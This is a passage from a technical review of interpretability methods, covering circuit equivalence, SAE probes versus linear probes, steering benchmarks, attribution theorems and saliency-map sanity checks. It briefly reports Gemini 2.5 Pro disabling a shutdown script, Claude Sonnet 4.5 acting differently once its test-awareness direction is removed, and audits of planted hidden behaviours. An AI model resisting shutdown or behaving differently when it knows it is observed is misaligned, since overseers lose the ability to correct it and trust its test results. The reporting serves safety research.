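Some people reply that rival explanations are not a problem if they are equally good for the purpose at hand. In their earlier paper, Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to classical mechanics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both without difficulty.

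The reply works when the rival explanations agree on every question someone will use them to answer. Circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ predict the model's output equally well on ordinary inputs. But if an engineer trusts $\{A\}$ and deletes node $A$ to stop the behaviour, the behaviour will continue because $B$ still copies the input.

How much agreement is enough depends on the task. For sorting inputs into two classes with a linear rule, Joshi and colleagues accept any reversible linear transformation of a model's features, because the rule can adjust to it. Steering a model towards a concept requires finding the group of dimensions that carries it, and editing one piece of knowledge requires finding the individual features.

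In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a standard that doesn't depend on a task. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They tested a method based on this idea on 600 small transformers, built to detect permutations using six known algorithms. All the models were at least 96% accurate, but comparing their internal representations clearly separated those that sort the numbers from those that count them. So explanations that predict nearly the same outputs can differ measurably.

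Some evidence suggests that rival circuits in language models are often interchangeable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a task in which the model continues a sequence of tokens it has seen before. Circuits from repeated runs on the same kind of input shared as few as 21% of their connections. Yet each did about as well on another run's test data as on its own, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared under most input conditions alone recovered nearly all of the accuracy, which suggests that many of the others are dispensable.

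Mahale's results support the opposite conclusion. Mahale searched for the circuit GPT-2 uses to pick the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John, trying thousands of combinations of settings from published work. The typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion, reached with 41% of the combinations, was that the behaviour occurs mainly in early layers. The next most common, reached with 28%, was that it occurs in late layers. The circuits also did not tend to succeed on the same examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 0 when there is none, was 0.015.

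Mahale's result comes from one model and one task, and many of the circuits weren't good. A third had only 10 connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. The bad circuits alone can't explain the low kappa, though, because it stayed below 0.05 at every size.

The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. In all but the smallest of their models, Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But those circuits were about 88% to 96% accurate, so two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree about 79% to 92% of the time. Circuits with equal average accuracy can therefore still fail on different inputs. Someone who only needs a small circuit that performs the task can use any of them, but someone who wants to know when the model will fail, or which layers to monitor, can't treat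 them as interchangeable.

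## The case for judging a tool by what it lets people do

Some researchers judge an explanation only by what people can do with it. They trust a tool when its users do better at some task than people who use simpler methods, and when someone can compare the results with known answers. They don't think it's enough for a tool to pass an internal check or give the only explanation that fits.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind came to this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs, when it measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations at a given sparsity. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, calls this a significant tactical error. A perfect reconstruction would be excellent news, but nobody expects one, and the team couldn't work out what a smaller reconstruction error allowed anyone to do. Reconstruction accuracy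 may also be a poor measure of whether the latents are right. On artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a goal that researchers can't yet test directly. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, a proxy task might be to find one that colleagues have planted in a current model. Google DeepMind advises trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. It would judge even attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks by their results on tasks.

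Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, had set a stricter condition in March 2025, that people should be able to describe the task without mentioning interpretability. None of the four internal checks meets this condition. Explained variance, for instance, means nothing without an SAE, whereas anyone can understand the task of catching harmful requests with a filter.

### Probes with and without SAEs

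A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect something about the input, such as whether a user is asking for help with a crime. A plain linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations. An SAE probe uses SAE latents instead, usually the few whose values differ most between positive and negative examples. If latents match the model's own concepts, an SAE probe should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so should do better on unfamiliar inputs.

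Smith and colleagues tested this prediction on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. They trained probes to detect harmful intent on 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in a text. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new innocent requests.

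They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite. Further SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

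Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original SAEs, this lowered the probe's performance by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had discarded information that hardly mattered until the prompts changed, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of the loss.

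Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, extended the comparison to 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They simulated a practitioner who has five ordinary methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then applies it to fresh test data. When they added SAE probes to the options, the practitioner picked one on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. (An extra option can hurt because a method sometimes does well on the validation data by luck.)

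On average, SAE probes did not improve results when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or many labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on eight datasets with altered inputs, such as text in a different language. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising SAE results had repeatedly fooled them, and that the advantage disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

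### Steering and the trouble with labels

Steering means changing a model's activations as it runs, for example to bring a concept into its output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting concepts and steering towards them, using 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. The concepts came from machine-written labels for SAE latents.

Another language model judged the steering by giving each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating lowers it heavily. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

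| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
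| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

Word counts, which don't involve the model, detected concepts far better than the SAE latents with matching labels. Integrated gradients did worse than chance, although their attributions satisfy completeness. Researchers designed the method to divide a single output among the input features, so its poor result at detecting concepts across many texts may be only weak evidence against it.

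Choosing latents with labelled examples closed most of the SAEs' gap in detection. This suggests that the labels were a large part of the problem, and Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE results at least partly to labels that often miss abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better labels. They matched latents to the tags that users of the question-and-answer forums on Stack Exchange had given their own posts, and kept only the best matches. For several forums, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA models, though not as well as prompting.

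The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs somewhat. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics, so those topics were probably easier. However, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed in the ratings for including the concept, which easier topics alone don't explain well. The original experiment tested a combination of dictionary, labels and steering method, so it couldn't show which of them caused the low score.

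Jørgensen and Hansen also think comparing steering with prompting can be unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it more for confirming what a latent represents than for use in products.

### Answers from tax audits

Tax audits offer a rare chance to compare attributions with known answers. Researchers working with the US Internal Revenue Service used line-by-line audits of randomly selected taxpayers to test whether explanation methods could correctly divide an overall risk of under-reporting among the lines of a return. The audits show how much each person misreported on each line.

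The explanations were better when the underlying model was better. But even with a theoretically perfect model, they did not reflect the true risk of each line. The researchers found that estimating those risks directly may be more accurate.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone has under-reported by $5,000, and an explanation attributes $4,000 to business expenses and $1,000 to charitable gifts. The attributions sum to the prediction. But if the audit finds that $1,000 came from expenses and $4,000 from gifts, an auditor who followed the explanation would have started with the wrong line. The attributions may still describe the model accurately, since it may be predicting false gifts from unusual expenses, but the auditor needs to know what is wrong with the return.

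Users may not notice when explanations fail to help them. In a realistic fraud-detection test with 3,735 case reviews, no type of explanation improved professional analysts' performance, but explanations consistently made the analysts more confident. This is a good reason to measure what people achieve with a tool instead of asking whether they find it useful.

### Discoveries that people could confirm

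Google DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones very well. They inspected the prompts, confirmed that only the harmless set contained questions, and removed such formatting differences before training the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find flaws in datasets, but they could get similar results with simpler methods.

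Google DeepMind's main example of useful work on model internals uses a much simpler tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. However, there is no known answer to check the 8% against. Google DeepMind considers it possible but unlikely that the direction contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour.

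Sometimes people don't need to look inside the model. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they specified in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

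Interpretability has also helped researchers build better models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples, including an attribution method from 2013 that Zeiler and Fergus used to find a state-of-the-art image classifier.

### Where task results mislead

The question marks also show a weakness of judging tools by tasks. If nobody had noticed them, a probe for harmful intent could have scored well just by detecting punctuation. Testing on unfamiliar data exposes this kind of error only if the accidental pattern is absent there, and researchers can't deliberately remove a pattern they haven't noticed.

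Success on one task may not carry over to another either. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways the proxy task could differ from the goal, and to replace the task when it stops tracking the goal. Barez and colleagues list the "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

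Failures can be just as hard to interpret. After their experiment, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, because harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, or the SAE may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as relevant ones. They write that they deprioritised SAE research because other groups had also reported negative results and clear successes against good baselines were scarce. The probing results alone would not have persuaded them.

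Other critics think that the standard rewards the wrong research. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, if interpretability tools have to beat methods that ignore the model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever beat those methods, whether or not it produced understanding. A commenter on Google DeepMind's statement made the related point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

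Google DeepMind accepts that part of the field should do open-ended research. It also argues that a proxy task can test understanding, because any falsifiable prediction can serve as one. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. This seems a good reply to the claim that tasks measure only usefulness. But it doesn't help much with ideas that may take years to produce a testable prediction, and Google DeepMind's preference for exploring for about two weeks before looking for a proxy task probably puts such ideas at a disadvantage.

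Judging a tool by what it lets people do is hardest when the task is ruling out hidden behaviour, because nobody has a list of the hidden behaviours in a real model. Researchers can plant some and see which tools help find them. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and an AI investigator that tries to identify the behaviour using different sets of tools. The investigator succeeded most often with tools that use a second model to write varied prompts. These tools don't look inside the target model, but *AuditBench* also includes SAEs and steering vectors, which do.

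A tool's success rate on planted behaviours may not apply to natural ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and a tool finds 80% of planted behaviours without false alarms. If it would also find 80% of natural ones, a search that finds nothing reduces the chance to about 2%. If it would find only 20% of them, the chance is still about 8%. Google DeepMind acknowledges a similar problem with an earlier exercise in which teams searched for a goal that other researchers had planted. The teams' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good text search could help a lot in finding the goal, and it is unclear whether that would work on a real hidden goal.

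## Attribution scores that add up to the output

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, $f = x_1 x_2$, and someone wants to explain its output of 1 at (1, 1). Integrated gradients follow a straight line from a baseline $(b_1, b_2)$ to the input. Along this line, the gradient for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, which averages $(1+b_2)/2$. Multiplying that average by the change in $x_1$, and doing the same for $x_2$, gives

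$$a_1 = \frac{(1-b_1)(1+b_2)}{2}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{(1-b_2)(1+b_1)}{2}$$

The attributions always add up to $1 - b_1 b_2$, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. How they divide that total depends on the baseline, and on the path if someone takes a different route:

| Baseline | Path | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
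| (0, 0) | Raise $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | Straight line | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Straight line | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | Straight line | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

All five explanations are complete. The model is symmetric in its two inputs, and at (1, 1) a small increase in either raises the output by the same amount. Yet the attribution of $x_1$ ranges from −0.5 to 1.

Defenders of attribution can reply that each baseline sets up a different comparison. From (0, 1), only $x_1$ has changed, so it should get all the credit. Even the −0.5 makes sense, because moving from (2, 0) to (1, 1) lowers $x_1$. This seems right for baselines, but it doesn't explain why the first two explanations in the table, which compare the same two points along different paths, disagree. The reply also means that the −0.5 doesn't show that raising $x_1$ would lower the output.

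SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, also requires choosing what value to give the model when a feature is absent. The marginal version fills in the absent feature from the baseline data, ignoring the features that are present. The conditional version uses only values that fit with the present features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

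For example, suppose $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, and the model outputs $x_1$. At (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. Marginal SHAP gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each, because knowing $x_2$ tells you as much about the output as knowing $x_1$. Both methods are complete, but conditional SHAP gives credit to a feature that the model doesn't use.

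Correlated features also cause problems in practice. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, generated data with 50 features and a target that was a weighted sum of them plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model and compared the feature rankings from SHAP and three other explanation methods with the true weights. With independent features, the rank correlations were close to 1. When the typical correlation between features was only about 0.2, the rank correlations mostly fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some of the 500 runs they were negative. However, the fitted models may have relied on features that were merely correlated with the true causes, and a faithful attribution would then also differ from the true weights.

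### Different models with the same attribution

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result. They prove that, without further assumptions, attributions from a large class of methods can't support conclusions of this kind. (PNAS published the final version in 2024.)

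The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, whether the baseline is a single input or a distribution. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the same attribution as if its own function were the whole model. By completeness, that attribution equals $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP are complete and linear.

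Now imagine a user who wants to know whether the output rises or falls as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. The user sees only the attributions and answers "falls" with a probability that may depend on them. Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "rises", in the worst case over all models whose output rises. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "falls", in the worst case over all models whose output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 is

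$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing does equally well. For example, someone who ignores the attributions and guesses "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The result holds for any two behaviours near the input, such as "changes" and "stays constant".

It needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take values outside the window from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$, and the baseline gives some probability to values there. An all-zeros baseline usually meets this condition. Second, the possible models include functions that behave in the required way inside the window and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized networks of ReLUs, units that output $\max(0, z)$, can represent such functions.

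The construction behind the theorem can be shown with two models of a single feature, which has a current value of 0 and a baseline of 1. In a window from −0.2 to 0.2, the first model outputs $x$ and the second outputs $-x$. From the window's edge to the baseline, each output follows a straight line to 0. The first model's line falls from 0.2 with a slope of −0.25, and the second's rises from −0.2 with a slope of 0.25. Both models output 0 at the input and at the baseline, so both have an attribution of 0, although the first is rising at the input and the second is falling. Both would have an attribution of 5 if the lines ended at −5 instead. If the baseline is a distribution, one can choose the slopes so that the average output over it has the required value.

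Since both models have the same attribution, the user answers "falls" with the same probability $r$ for each. Specificity is then at most $1 - r$ and sensitivity at most $r$, which gives the theorem's inequality. A smaller window doesn't help, because the baseline is still outside it and the lines outside the window can still be chosen to make the attributions match.

### Where the plain gradient succeeds

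The gradient doesn't depend on a baseline, so this construction doesn't work against it. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the task of deciding whether the output hardly changes near the input or changes by at least twice as much. They state that a test based on the gradient has perfect sensitivity and specificity if the window is small enough, while complete and linear methods still can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

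The gradient's success is somewhat narrower than this suggests, because the proof chooses a window to suit each model, while the proposition states that one window works for all differentiable models. If the class is rich, no single window can work, because for any window fixed in advance, some model is flat at the input and becomes steep just inside that window. For a given model, though, the gradient describes a small enough neighbourhood, and a complete attribution may not.

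Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem occurs outside specially built pairs of models. They consider functions of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For example, if $n = 2$ and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is $0.36a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. When $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time, the attribution is negative although raising $x$ would raise the output.

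They then turned to trained networks, using five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each and tested attributions on 20 examples per network, with two tasks:

- Recourse: would raising a feature increase the output more than lowering it? A rejected loan applicant might want to know this.
- Spurious features: do small changes in a feature affect the output unusually strongly? A hospital might ask this about a watermark on X-rays.

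The right answers came from running the network on copies of each example with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The test for recourse was whether the attribution exceeded a threshold, while the test for spurious features used only the attribution's absolute value.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. For integrated gradients, a baseline of each feature's minimum generally did better than one of all zeros, but a user couldn't know this in advance. On the tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input). On images, every method was near chance, so those results don't show that completeness caused the poor scores. Both tasks also concern small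 changes, which favours local methods.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task and then querying the model directly. For example, someone might want to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect this over 90% of the time with no false alarms. That is a lot of runs for one question about ten pixels, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

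### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over every model in a rich class, so a single misleading pair is enough to reduce them to the level of guessing. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such pairs. A user who knows more about the model may do better. For a linear model, all these methods recover the behaviour exactly. But knowing only that the output can't change too fast doesn't help, because the construction still works with gentle slopes. The proof doesn't cover conditional SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result.

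The theorem limits what a user can infer from integrated gradients attributions about changes near the input. The method still satisfies completeness and linearity, and its attributions correctly divide the difference from the baseline according to its own rule. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

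The closest follow-up, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), broadens the case against attributions. It starts with all the models a person considers possible that give the observed prediction. An explanation rules some of them out, and it counts as informative if the remaining models are simpler as a group, measured by how well they could fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. The gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative about those known to have low slopes and curvature. The two papers therefore reach different conclusions about the gradient, but both conclude that users need to know something about the model besides its attributions. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could vouch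 for a model's smoothness or show that an explanation holds throughout a region.

Some practitioners think this sets the bar too high. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for rejecting methods because nobody has perfectly defined what they measure, and it treats such criticisms mostly as guidance for future research. This reply is fair if people use attributions to decide what to examine next, but much weaker if they use them to tell a loan applicant what to change.

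### Exact totals in a trained network

Kakati and Puhan examined what exact conservation shows in VMamba, a real image classifier. VMamba scans an image in four directions and carries a running state along each of the resulting sequences. At every step, it multiplies a step size, an input matrix and the content at that position, all of which depend on the input. An attribution method needs a rule for dividing such a product among its factors.

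Their method, MambaLIFT, extends DeepLIFT and explains the difference between a class's logit at the image and at a baseline. For a product $y = ab$ that starts from $a^0$ and $b^0$, the change in $y$ includes an interaction $\Delta a\,\Delta b$, which it splits equally:

$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

For $x_1 x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), this again gives each factor 0.5. With three factors, each gets a third of the three-way interaction.

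Kakati and Puhan checked the total at 138 places in the smaller of two VMamba models and 194 in the larger. The largest relative error was $1.7 \times 10^{-15}$, about as exact as standard double-precision arithmetic allows.

Kakati and Puhan also planted four faults in their code. They swapped scan directions, left out two pathways, ran part of the calculation at lower precision, and gave the activation function SiLU the wrong derivative for values that don't differ from the baseline. Their tests caught all four, but the wrong derivative left conservation intact, so even a total that is right to 15 digits doesn't guarantee that the code is free of bugs. The method multiplies each change by a multiplier, so when the change is zero, a wrong multiplier doesn't affect the product. It can still make the map wrong. If two inputs change by opposite amounts and cancel, the method passes an error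 to each, and these errors also cancel in the total. Kakati and Puhan caught this fault by moving the baseline extremely close to the image, where the multipliers should match the ordinary gradient.

They then changed the method's choices one at a time. Every option below conserves its total. The last column gives the rank correlation between the new map and the one it replaces.

| Original choice | Alternative | Correlation |
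|---|---|---|
| Share three-factor interactions equally | Combine the factors in pairs | 0.995–0.997 |
| Share three-factor interactions equally | Credit the factor that changes last | 0.83–0.85 |
| Carry the state back using a midpoint coefficient | Use the coefficient from the image | 0.94 |
| Carry the state back using a midpoint coefficient | Use the coefficient from the baseline | 0.54 |
| Mean-colour baseline | Blurred image (strongest blur) | 0.30 |
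| Mean-colour baseline | White image | 0.22 |
| Mean-colour baseline | Black image | 0.11 |

The baseline matters most here. It would be natural to put this down to the different questions that different baselines ask. But the average logit difference was 8.94 for the mean-colour baseline, 8.93 for black and 8.98 for white. The three maps explain almost the same amount and have little in common. (Ranking every pixel is a strict comparison, since two maps can highlight the same animal and order its pixels differently.)

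Kakati and Puhan tested whether the relevance of VMamba's internal mechanisms predicts the effects of interventions. They reset one mechanism in one block to its baseline value and measured how far the logit fell. With random-noise baselines, the correlation between relevance and this fall was 0.29 for the content that enters the state, 0.06 for the content that bypasses it and −0.11 for memory, the information carried from earlier positions. Memory received 30% of the logit difference in total, but when they stopped the model from carrying differences forward in any block, the logit rose by 29% of that difference.

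Part of this mismatch is unavoidable. The effect of resetting a whole branch of the model differed by 0.54 to 0.93 logits from the sum of the effects of resetting its mechanisms separately, so no set of shares that add up could match all of these effects. For extremely small changes, relevance and intervention effects agreed to within about 0.14%. The method therefore predicts the effects of interventions near the baseline it uses, but not those of the large interventions that people usually care about.

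### A method that misses its total

Kakati and Puhan also compared their method with MambaLRP, an older method based on relevance propagation, using a test called pixel flipping. They replaced pixels with the mean colour, once starting with those that had the largest attributions and once starting with those that had the smallest. The score is the area between the two curves of the class's logit. It is high if the logit falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. These are the results for the smaller model:

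| Method | Median gap between the sum and its target | Pixel-flipping score |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT | 0.00001% | 4.16 |
| MambaLRP | 31% | 3.88 |
| Integrated gradients, four noise baselines | Complete in theory | 2.54 |
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour baseline | Complete in theory | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 82% | 0.12 |
| Random map | No target | 0.01 |

The sum of MambaLRP's scores differed from the model's output by almost a third, yet MambaLRP did much better than both versions of integrated gradients on the pixel-replacement test. The version with a mean-colour baseline did worse than the other, even though the test replaces pixels with that same colour.

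Kakati and Puhan don't think MambaLRP's gap indicates a bug. MambaLRP explains the logit itself, so constants such as biases and the fixed shifts in the normalisation layers absorb part of the relevance. These constants cancel in MambaLIFT, as they do in DeepLIFT. The original MambaLRP study used a model without these shifts or MLP blocks, so fewer constants could absorb relevance. Comparing the two gaps directly would be misleading because the methods' scores are meant to add up to different totals.

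The choice of rule for the convolution layers mattered more than the total did. One setting in MambaLIFT gives extra weight to contributions that point in the same direction as the layer's overall change. The method conserves its total at any value of this setting, but raising the setting from 0 to 0.15 increased the score from 2.79 to 4.10 on the images that Kakati and Puhan used for tuning.

Pixel-flipping results also depend on what replaces the pixels. When Kakati and Puhan used blurred pixels instead of the mean colour, MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP nearly vanished on the smaller model, and the two methods were equivalent on the larger one. But integrated gradients with the noise baselines remained well behind MambaLIFT under both kinds of replacement, so the mean colour doesn't fully explain their low score.

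### Relevance compared with removing words

Relevance propagation in transformers also has to split relevance between the factors of a product, because attention multiplies values from other tokens by attention weights. Ali and colleagues hold the weights constant and send all the relevance through the values. A later method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values. Both methods conserve relevance within each layer, except for a small term that keeps the calculation stable.

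*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows what equal splitting does to a product of three numbers. Suppose the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the method first gives 12 to the bracket and 12 to $x_3$, then splits the bracket's 12 equally, so the relevances of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets of relevances add up to 24, and both networks compute the same function.

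You et al. found the same effect in two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication, so they computed the same function and should have received identical attribution maps. Integrated gradients did give identical maps, but AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79.

They compared these maps with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one feature is removed. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with these scores, and AttnLRP was close to zero. They then tested BERT, an older language model from Google, on the sentiment of film reviews, removing one token at a time:

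| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, single sentences | Correlation with leave-one-out, full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Ignoring the attention weights helped on single sentences, mostly in the middle and later layers. You et al. suspect that a major source of error is how AttnLRP handles softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. AttnLRP approximates softmax linearly at the current scores, which works badly when removing a token would change those scores a lot.

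However, leave-one-out scores aren't a ground truth for each input's share of the output. In the product of 2, 3 and 4, setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24, so the three scores add up to 72. A complete attribution must add up to 24, so it can't equal these scores, though equal shares of 8 would have the same pattern. The ranking of methods also depends on the test. When You and colleagues removed many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP scored 0.83 on single sentences, slightly higher than Ali and colleagues' method (0.79) and leave-one-out (0.78).

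### Networks with random weights

Replacing all of a classifier's weights with random numbers makes its output meaningless, but its integrated gradients scores will still add up to the difference between its outputs for the input and the baseline. A correct total therefore doesn't show whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two randomised controls to test whether saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as images, depend on what a model has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map hardly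 changes, it can't help anyone find out what the model has learned.

The gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolution layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

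Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been given random weights, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions stayed high. But the correlation between the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline probably remained because the method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. A pixel that equals the baseline gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of an object on a black background survives.

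Other methods may share this fault, since the usual axioms tend to make all their scores resemble gradients multiplied by inputs. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the scores match this product exactly for a linear model. For other models, they bound the difference by how strongly the model curves, provided the method is stable under small changes to the model. The bound may be loose for deep networks, since they may curve a lot.

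Later work made the tests harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with several objects and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. Its earlier failure may be partly due to the original images, where the object to classify was often the only thing with clear edges. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested were sensitive to randomizing the weights, except those that modify gradients during backpropagation.

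Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went further and argued that a good map shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank whether the upper layers are trained or random. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it, many of the class scores also stayed similar after Binder and colleagues randomised a layer, so the explanation should stay similar too. When they tested methods by covering parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation and several kinds of relevance propagation did clearly better than integrated gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done badly in tests with random weights.

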